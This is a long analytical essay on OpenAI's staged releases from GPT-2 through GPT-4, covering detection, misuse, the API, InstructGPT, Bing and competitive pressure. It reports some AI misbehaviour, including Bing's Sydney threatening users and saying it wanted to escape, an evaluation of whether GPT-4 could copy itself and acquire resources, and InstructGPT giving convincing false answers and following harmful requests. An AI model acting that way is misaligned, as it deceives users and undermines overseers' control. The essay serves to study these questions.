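### What the nine months taught

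The report by Solaiman and colleagues and OpenAI's accompanying posts contain findings on how convincing GPT-2's text was, how well software could detect it, and what people did with it.

In an early study, Cornell's researchers showed people articles written with GPT-2 and real articles from the *New York Times*. In one group, 72 percent judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for the real ones. The researchers simulated a disinformation campaign in which a person generates many texts and picks some to use, so the result probably overstates how credible GPT-2's articles would be without that selection. OpenAI said in August that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

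A later Cornell survey rated the credibility of three of the sizes on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in its November announcement that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

That reasoning is sound if releasing the 774-million-parameter model was safe. But a developer who compares each model only with the one before could approve a long series of small increases without asking whether the total is acceptable. The last step added 0.19 points, while the two steps together added 0.84. OpenAI also had other evidence, including the lack of visible misuse, but the survey alone could not show that text people rated nearly seven out of ten was harmless.

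Detection went less well than OpenAI had hoped. Its best detector, another language model trained to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, caught about 95 percent of the full model's texts. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. The difference matters because most text online at the time came from people, so even a small error rate would flag many human texts. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was 95 percent accurate on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would then be human-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

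Larger models produced text that was harder to detect, and fine-tuning lowered detection accuracy further. But detectors became more accurate when researchers trained them on the output of larger models. OpenAI said it published the full model partly to help researchers build better detectors. It acknowledged that publishing its detector would also help people evade it.

The Middlebury researchers showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, Marxists and anarchists. Outside the laboratory, the discussions of misuse that OpenAI found were about spam and phishing, and in November it still reported "no strong evidence of misuse".

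Most of these lessons didn't require a public release. Cornell and Middlebury worked with models that OpenAI had shared privately, and OpenAI built its main detector itself. It could also have learned how persuasive the model was without publishing it. Public release showed what people chose to do with the smaller models, and OpenAI couldn't have learned otherwise whether anyone would use them for propaganda. It also let outsiders whom OpenAI had not selected work with the models. By July, other researchers had published a tool for spotting generated text, and a start-up had built a program on GPT-2 that completed computer code.

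### How long OpenAI could hold the model back

OpenAI did not expect to keep the full model to itself for long. In February it wrote that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that withholding the weights would only limit how many initially did so. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, was one of those who replicated GPT-2. He had been given access to Google's specialised chips, and his June 2019 account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes struggling with their confusing documentation and solving many problems by trial and error. He had intended to publish his model but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

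Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, also withheld the large version of its model, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that had built a similar system called Grover. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". As of 20 August, no one had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size.

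Before OpenAI's last release, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 built at Brown University. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, Gokaslan and Cohen, aged 23 and 24, wanted to show that this kind of work did not take an elite laboratory with a great deal of money and many PhDs.

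OpenAI still waited until 5 November to make the final release, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then, as OpenAI acknowledged, others had released even larger language models. It said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release. The last weeks of the delay therefore helped provide that example but did little to limit access to large language models.

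So OpenAI's caution delayed public access to a model of this size by a little over six months. The delay depended partly on others' willingness to wait, and a single group that disagreed could end it. OpenAI had also made replication easier by publishing its method. Its announcement explained that the training data came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points. A developer that kept its methods secret, or whose model cost far more to train, could probably delay replication for longer.

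Replication also affected OpenAI's own decisions. It released the 355-million-parameter model in May partly because many others could already train something similar. This reasoning is sensible, because withholding a model does little to protect people when they can get an equivalent elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious group able to train such a model determines when the others release theirs.

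### The dispute over whether the caution was excessive

In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that makes sense only to people who expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly different version, in which the caution is "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" the model. The current page says OpenAI "initially" didn't release it. OpenAI seems to have softened the passage and made it more accurate. Altman went further in 2026 and called the fear "a misplaced worry".

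Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and was first author of the May update, objected to the 2025 account. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step, so the release already followed the philosophy that the company now contrasted with it. He added that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. According to The Decoder, he also considered the caution reasonable given the information available at the time. He recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it.

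The documents from 2019 support him about the motive. OpenAI justified withholding the model by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and it expected such concerns to grow over time. It did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. His claim that the release was incremental is true from May onwards, but in February OpenAI announced only that it would publish a small model and discuss the matter again in six months. Altman's description of a strategy the company discovered along the way fits this better than a plan it had from the start.

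GPT-2's release also differed from iterative deployment as OpenAI later practised it, because the full model existed before the first small one came out. OpenAI and its partners could therefore examine the full model before its release. With successive generations, the next model does not exist yet, so people have to guess how far their experience with the current one will apply. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that the changes between OpenAI's future systems would be that small.

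Brundage was most worried about how OpenAI might use the story. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would stop releasing models. About six weeks after its post, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). GPT-2's harmlessness would be a poor reason for that change, since OpenAI wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

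### What a harmless outcome can show

Altman's verdict has some support. Nobody in the dispute claims that machine-written propaganda surged once the full model was free to download, as it should have if only the delay had been preventing it. Better defences probably do not explain this, because OpenAI did not think its own detector was accurate enough to rely on. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to propagandists, who could already hire people. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but probably not on the scale OpenAI had feared.

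This doesn't settle whether the caution was a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in February 2019 the full model had a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of damage, that nine months of study would reveal the danger in time, and that waiting would forgo 2 units of benefit. Waiting would be the right choice because it would prevent 5 units of damage on average, yet 19 times out of 20 the worry would look misplaced afterwards. Brundage's defence follows this reasoning. Its weak point is the assumption that study would reveal the danger in time, and the case provides little evidence for that. OpenAI learned that people believed the text, that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors were not good enough, and it went ahead on schedule. It never said how bad a result would have to be to stop the release.

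The experience influenced how OpenAI handled weights. It offered its next large language model only through its own servers, and it did not release another open model until August 2025, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). By then OpenAI was saying that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person might modify them, including by fine-tuning, as the Middlebury researchers had done with GPT-2.

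## GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022: access through a controlled interface

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Instead, on 11 June 2020, the company opened an API to selected customers. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's servers, where the model ran, and received a continuation.

### What a developer can do with a hosted model

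Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can record what people ask for and what the model produces. It can limit the length of answers and the number of requests, and filter what reaches the user. It can also replace the model for all customers at once, or close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. OpenAI had none of these powers over the copies of GPT-2 that people downloaded.

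OpenAI (2020) said it chose an API because it would help fund research, let smaller businesses use a model too large for them to run, and make misuse easier to deal with. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model, so the company had to rethink how to release it.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that an API can reduce transparency and centralise power, because the provider decides which uses to allow. The provider's control is also incomplete. Solaiman points out that some attacks on a model require only the ability to query it. Outside researchers also worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through the API.

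### From private beta to open sign-up

The API began as a free private beta that OpenAI planned to run for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early users included Reddit, the study site Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, which had already studied GPT-2. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by late September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

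A customer also needed OpenAI's approval before releasing a product to the public. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered a product especially easy to misuse if people could generate large amounts of text on any subject, and safer if, for example, a person checked the output or the software kept to a few topics.

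In November 2021, 17 months after the launch, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, crediting its progress on safeguards. Developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, though OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. It also banned some kinds of content, including adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. OpenAI later said it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, but it did not say what level of performance it had required before opening access.

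### AI Dungeon

The adult-content ban followed a failure earlier that year in AI Dungeon, an online game made by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. Players typed what their characters did or said, and a language model continued the story. The game launched in December 2019 with GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI promoted the game as an example of the technology's creative and commercial potential.

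In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were prompting it to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. But players had noticed in the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and had posted warnings online. The failure was discovered through use, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect, but the players who saw it first could not correct the model. After the game adopted GPT-3, OpenAI took about nine months to find the problem in text that its own servers were producing.

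OpenAI also had reason to expect trouble, because its review process treated open-ended products like AI Dungeon as risky. Yet Wired reported that OpenAI had exempted Latitude from the content filters it required of most customers.

The companies' accounts differ on who first raised concerns about the stories. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says that Latitude noticed them and approached OpenAI. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* says that OpenAI shared its concerns first, and that Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling players.

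Once both companies knew about the problem, Latitude responded quickly but poorly. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. An automatic system banned some people by mistake, and moderators read players' private stories until Latitude stopped the practice in August. Players also discovered unsafe material in the text that Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but later found that OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem. As a result, Latitude had banned some players for content they had not asked the game to write.

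Latitude later switched to a different main AI provider. Cutting off a customer has less effect if the customer can go elsewhere, and by 2022 there were alternatives to GPT-3. Solaiman found that large companies had mostly kept their most powerful language models closed since GPT-2. But EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, had published its models in full, and Meta had released a downloadable model with as many parameters as GPT-3.

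### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) looks back on nearly two years of the API. It mainly argues that OpenAI learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone.

OpenAI designed its guidelines and detection systems mainly to counter influence operations, in which people use misleading content to sway public opinion, and malware written with Codex, its model for computer code. It then stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common.

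OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater danger. This is good evidence that a company can learn from how people use its model, although OpenAI needed only a small pilot to learn this.

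OpenAI's original fear of influence operations may still have been justified, even though none appeared among its examples of misuse. Application review gave propagandists a reason to stay away or hide their purpose. A careful state-backed group might also write a modest number of ordinary-looking posts, which would be harder to spot than repetitive spam. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing. It gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases and said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics, so outsiders could not check how common each kind of misuse was.

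OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy. It had also treated GPT-3 at first as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It then built software to recognise hate speech, erotic content and other material that broke its rules, and used this software to clean the training data for later models.

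### How customers' prompts shaped InstructGPT

GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked. This more ordinary fault led to the clearest case of people's use of one model shaping the next. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue web text, and a request on a web page can be followed by more requests. When asked in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 listed other story ideas. Customers got around this by putting worked examples in their prompts.

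To train GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI needed to know what instructions people would give, but people seldom gave plain instructions to a model that didn't follow them. So OpenAI hired contractors, known as labellers, to write the first prompts. The labellers based some of these on uses that people had described when applying for the API. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on this material and released it in beta in January 2021. Customers then supplied real instructions through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training.

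Ouyang and colleagues describe how they trained the later versions in three steps.

1. Example answers. About 40 labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.

2. A reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences. This model gives each output a score *r*. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

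3. Reinforcement learning. The model from the first step answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from the first step's version, because it might otherwise have found odd answers that the reward model overrated. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to limit the loss of other skills.

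The customers' share of the prompts rose from one step to the next:

| Step | Written by labellers | From API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

(The first row overstates the labellers' variety, because OpenAI made several training prompts out of a single instruction.)

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21 percent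 of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that people struggled to bring out with prompts, so the result did not mean that the small model knew more than the large one. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

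Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time. The academic collections leaned towards tasks that software can mark easily, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. OpenAI could hardly have known these proportions without customers. But InstructGPT was trained on labellers' rankings as well as customers' prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompts alone contributed.

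On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, a year after InstructGPT's first beta and more than 19 months after GPT-3's launch. The deployed models used the same human feedback as the published ones but a slightly different training method. OpenAI used training with human feedback again for ChatGPT later that year.

### What this feedback could not correct

The gains were largest for faults that a labeller could see by reading a single answer. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. It produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, which also made the model better at following harmful instructions.

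A deliberately chosen example in the paper shows how the method could make a fault harder to see, as Wentworth feared. When prompted to explain why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced obvious nonsense about tasting enlightenment. InstructGPT's answer, based on the same false premise, was that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, although no hard scientific evidence supports this. Both answers are wrong, but InstructGPT's sounds much more like a real one, and a reader might believe a similar answer on a less silly subject.

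The training also had no way to measure harm that builds up over time, because each training episode consisted of one prompt and one answer. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports that Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, later recalled clear warning signs of users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots. Someone ranking separate answers would be unlikely to notice this attachment, because each message might look harmless on its own.

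The labellers also did not know how an answer would be used. OpenAI stopped asking them to judge whether outputs were potentially harmful because this required too much guesswork about later use. It trained only on prompts from the Playground, where it was easier to get informed consent, and left out those from finished products. The people who used those products therefore had little direct influence on the training. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that these users' interests could differ from those of the company offering the product, for example if the company wanted a model that kept people on its platform for as long as possible.

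People who never used GPT-3 had even less influence, and little information to help them adapt. OpenAI knew that the model had greatly sped up copywriting and summarising for some workers, and that this sometimes contributed to job losses, but it said it did not understand the net effects well. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, a set of joint recommendations, advises developers to publicly disclose lessons about safety and misuse. In March 2022, five weeks after InstructGPT became the default model, OpenAI published a research agenda on how Codex might affect the labour market and invited outside researchers to help.

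## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: did the releases speed the race?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3. OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4, the next model generation, in August, so it already had a stronger model when the public began using ChatGPT. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

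ChatGPT was a small step in capability, because OpenAI's API customers were already using GPT-3.5, but it reached far more people. More than a million tried it within days, according to *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, although OpenAI had deliberately kept the launch low-key. Anyone could now type a question and get an answer without writing a program or learning how to word a prompt. OpenAI's argument for small steps is about capability, but ChatGPT showed that a release can have a large effect on society even when capability barely increases.

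GPT-4 was a bigger step in capability, though an uneven one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) places GPT-4 around the 90th percentile of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. On an advanced high-school calculus exam, GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade, 1 out of 5, and GPT-4 got a 4. But the two models got the same mark for writing on the Graduate Record Examination, and both ranked in the bottom 5 percent at competitive programming.

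OpenAI had predicted some of this progress. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, it accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict the next word in OpenAI's own code. It also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. One test checks whether a model judges a bet by the odds or by how the bet turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. The continuity assumption therefore held for broad measures of performance but not for some specific skills, which is a problem if the danger comes from a specific skill.

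### From ChatGPT's users to GPT-4

ChatGPT came too late to influence GPT-4's main training, but it influenced the post-training. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to train the reward model that scored GPT-4's answers. OpenAI relied mainly on prompts from its real traffic, with users' consent, to teach GPT-4 what to refuse. In the company's own tests on difficult prompts, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI applied lessons from ChatGPT to GPT-4 in under four months, whereas InstructGPT had taken a year to go from first beta to default model.

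OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 still made things up, often more convincingly than earlier models. Users might therefore trust it too much and stop checking its answers. Wentworth's worry that training can leave less noticeable faults in place applies here too.

Outside experts had tested GPT-4 before its release. Lauren Kahn, a national security researcher, told the Financial Times (2023) that she had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. She and other testers found that the answers became considerably safer during testing. The test most relevant to Carlsmith's "first critical try" was run by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources. The center found the model ineffective at this, but OpenAI had not given the center the final version, which was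 better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Still, GPT-4 had more time for testing than many of its successors.

Teachers had no such preparation. ChatGPT arrived in the middle of the school year, and two months later OpenAI released a tool for recognising AI-written text. On a deliberately difficult set of texts, the tool caught 26 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human ones. If 100 essays out of 1,000 came from a chatbot, a tool with those error rates would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 written by students. An essay from Santa Clara University argued that OpenAI must have expected students to hand in ChatGPT's work and could have consulted teachers and students first. That seems right, because OpenAI had known since GPT-2 how hard detection was and did not need a public release to learn that some students would cheat.

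### The Bing tests in India

OpenAI shared GPT-4 with Microsoft, its largest investor, in the summer of 2022. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft previewed a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot based on the model. The chatbot soon began threatening users. In a long exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it claimed that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him.

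Microsoft quickly limited the chatbot's answers. This part of the story fits OpenAI's theory well, because the failure was obvious and the company running the servers could act at once. But Fortune (February 2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used Sydney months before Roose did. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that the results had helped with the new Bing. According to The Decoder, Microsoft knew before the launch that its bot was a little strange.

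In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft had let people in India use an early version of ChatGPT without completing the compulsory safety review. Mowshowitz, who quotes their investigation in *OpenAI #16*, identifies the model as an early GPT-4. OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley heard about "the breach" only when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

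According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, a joint safety board set up by Microsoft and OpenAI was responsible for the review, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India but later confirmed it. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a limited test before general release. On paper, the companies also had the rest of the arrangement, a body to review the evidence and decide. If the *New Yorker* account is right, Microsoft ran the test without that body's approval, and OpenAI's directors learned of it by accident. Users in India were in effect testing the product, but their complaints did not prevent the same kind of behaviour from appearing in February. Mowshowitz adds that the episode permanently affected later models, because the idea of Sydney entered their training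 data.

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against adding an unreleased version of GPT-4 to Bing too early, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft went ahead with the integration. A developer that supplies its model to a powerful partner loses some control over the pace of release, even if the weights never leak.

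### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

OpenAI had considered the race before releasing GPT-4. In the system card, OpenAI defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing between developers will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gives this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the release, such as different timing, publicity or commercial terms, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that quieter publicity than GPT-3's would reduce acceleration, as would delaying GPT-4 by another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

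The system card does not name the indicators or give the size of the predicted effects, so its forecast is compatible with very different outcomes. If a six-month delay had held rivals back by only one month, OpenAI would have lost five months of its lead, and the rest of the world would have gained one month before the rivals' next models. If the delay had held rivals back by almost six months, OpenAI would have lost little of its lead, and everyone would have gained nearly half a year. Nobody can check the forecast against events, because it concerns releases that never took place.

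OpenAI added that it had learned from recent deployments that quiet publicity has limits, especially when people can easily use a new ability. It named no product, but ChatGPT fits the description. ChatGPT also makes it harder to believe that the six months of caution over GPT-4 slowed the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that period, and a chatbot with millions of users probably outweighed any calming effect that GPT-4's delay may have had on rivals.

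A separate evaluation for the system card concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products there. OpenAI called its methods for forecasting acceleration experimental. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4's release, but it had announced the plan in February, so ChatGPT is more likely than GPT-4 to have prompted it.

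Competition was one reason OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2. Its technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. OpenAI had published its method for GPT-2 in 2019, and others, including two graduate students, soon copied the model. Secrecy probably slows rivals down, but it also gives outside researchers less to work with, and helping them learn is one of the reasons for releasing models.

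### What followed ChatGPT

Google was the first rival to react publicly. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to its search business. KubeDojo's *The Product Shock* recounts that Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to selected testers. Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

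After ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in late January 2023, reportedly of about $10 billion. Fortune (January 2023), whose reporters had seen documents about the deal, reported that OpenAI would in return in effect hand over control to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid more than the capital invested.

These events came soon after ChatGPT, but much of the work behind them came before it.

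| Date | Event | What existed before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Reports of a "code red" at Google | LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had announced in 2021 |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces its new investment | Talks between the companies, which the press reported in October 2022 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | LaMDA, on which Google based Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft previews the new Bing | GPT-4, which Microsoft had received in the summer |
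| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic opens Claude to customers | Both models |

None of the models in the table exists because of ChatGPT. Google answered with Bard in less than ten weeks, which it could do only because it already had a suitable model. ChatGPT made Google more willing to release one. There is therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT sped up the release of chatbots, but almost none from these first months that it sped up the underlying research.

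Any effect on research would have come later and mainly through money, because investors could now see how many people wanted such a product. Microsoft's talks with OpenAI show that large investors were interested before ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, which very likely affected how much they and others were prepared to spend.

### What would have happened without it

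If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private but changed nothing else, Microsoft would probably still have launched a chatbot in Bing early in 2023. It had the model and had tested chat in India, and The Siasat Daily reports that Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. Google would then have faced a direct challenge to its main business about ten weeks after ChatGPT's actual release. This suggests that ChatGPT brought the public contest forward by a few months. But Bing might have made a smaller impression, because Microsoft at first admitted only a limited number of users.

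This comparison is generous to OpenAI because Bing also used an OpenAI model. Without OpenAI's models, Microsoft would have had much less to challenge Google with. Other companies were developing chatbots, but they didn't have to release them. Google had kept LaMDA largely to itself for more than a year, and no one knows how much longer it would have done so.

OpenAI also believed it was already in a race. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Altman pushed for ChatGPT's launch partly to beat competitors and partly to observe real-world use, although some staff doubted it was ready. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, fear of a release by Anthropic was enough to hasten OpenAI's own, even though Anthropic was holding its model back at the time.

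### Anthropic's choice

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other OpenAI employees left in 2020 and then founded Anthropic. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its language model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

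The best-known comparison of the two companies' choices is CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published in October 2023. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a research group at Georgetown University. The paper asks how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI, and its answer is costly signals, statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. Imbrie and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

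- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs come at the start, like the cost of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs continue into the future, for example through regular verification.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as with an investment in models that people can understand more easily.

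Imbrie and colleagues treat OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as a signal of this sort. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received the card well, but it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI took safety seriously, because ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed it. They suppose that OpenAI saw no need to publish similar safety tests for ChatGPT because its customers already had GPT-3.5.

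They class Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up income for as long as it waited. They write that by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman confronted her about the paper not long before the board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within five days, and she lost her seat. The paper was about signals that policymakers can read and was not meant to advise companies on when to release their models, but it clearly praised Anthropic.

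Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude could work as a signal only if people knew about it, and few people outside the industry knew in 2022 that Claude existed. Anthropic explained the delay in March 2023, the same month it opened Claude to customers.

Anthropic's delay also did little to slow the race. It kept a capable chatbot from the public for a little over half a year, until OpenAI released one. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 for about as long, and both delays ended because another group chose to release. Still, Anthropic had a suitable model and waited, which counts against the claim that somebody always releases a model as soon as it is ready.

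### Waiting for society to adapt

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist widely read in the AI safety community, made the fullest case against OpenAI in early March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out. His Astral Codex Ten essay, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, replies to the plan Altman published in February. Alexander compares the plan to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. Readers would welcome the promise but wonder who decides when that moment has come and why the company keeps pumping oil in the meantime.

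Alexander argues that Altman's case for a gradual transition actually supports a much slower policy. OpenAI would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted to it and safety researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. Instead, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch Bing in February 2023 and was about to announce GPT-4 when he wrote. In his view, nobody could think that society had even partly adapted to any of them. He considers OpenAI gradual only in that it did not do years of research in secret and then release everything at once.

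He also complains that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the years left before AI becomes dangerous. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031 within a year, which seemed to leave safety researchers eight years instead of the 20 they had expected.

Alexander himself suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. Their dates are also hard to use as evidence of acceleration, because a release can move forecasts earlier either by bringing AI closer or by showing people that it was already closer than they had realised. Researchers lose time only in the first case, and in the second they benefit from a more accurate forecast.

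He then tries to construct better arguments for OpenAI than OpenAI had published. In one, a careful company is two years ahead of careless ones. It can use up that lead by slowing down now, while researchers study how to stop a chatbot from using bad language, or save it for the two years just before AI can invent weapons. Research in those later years would be worth more, so the company should stay ahead for now and slow down near the end.

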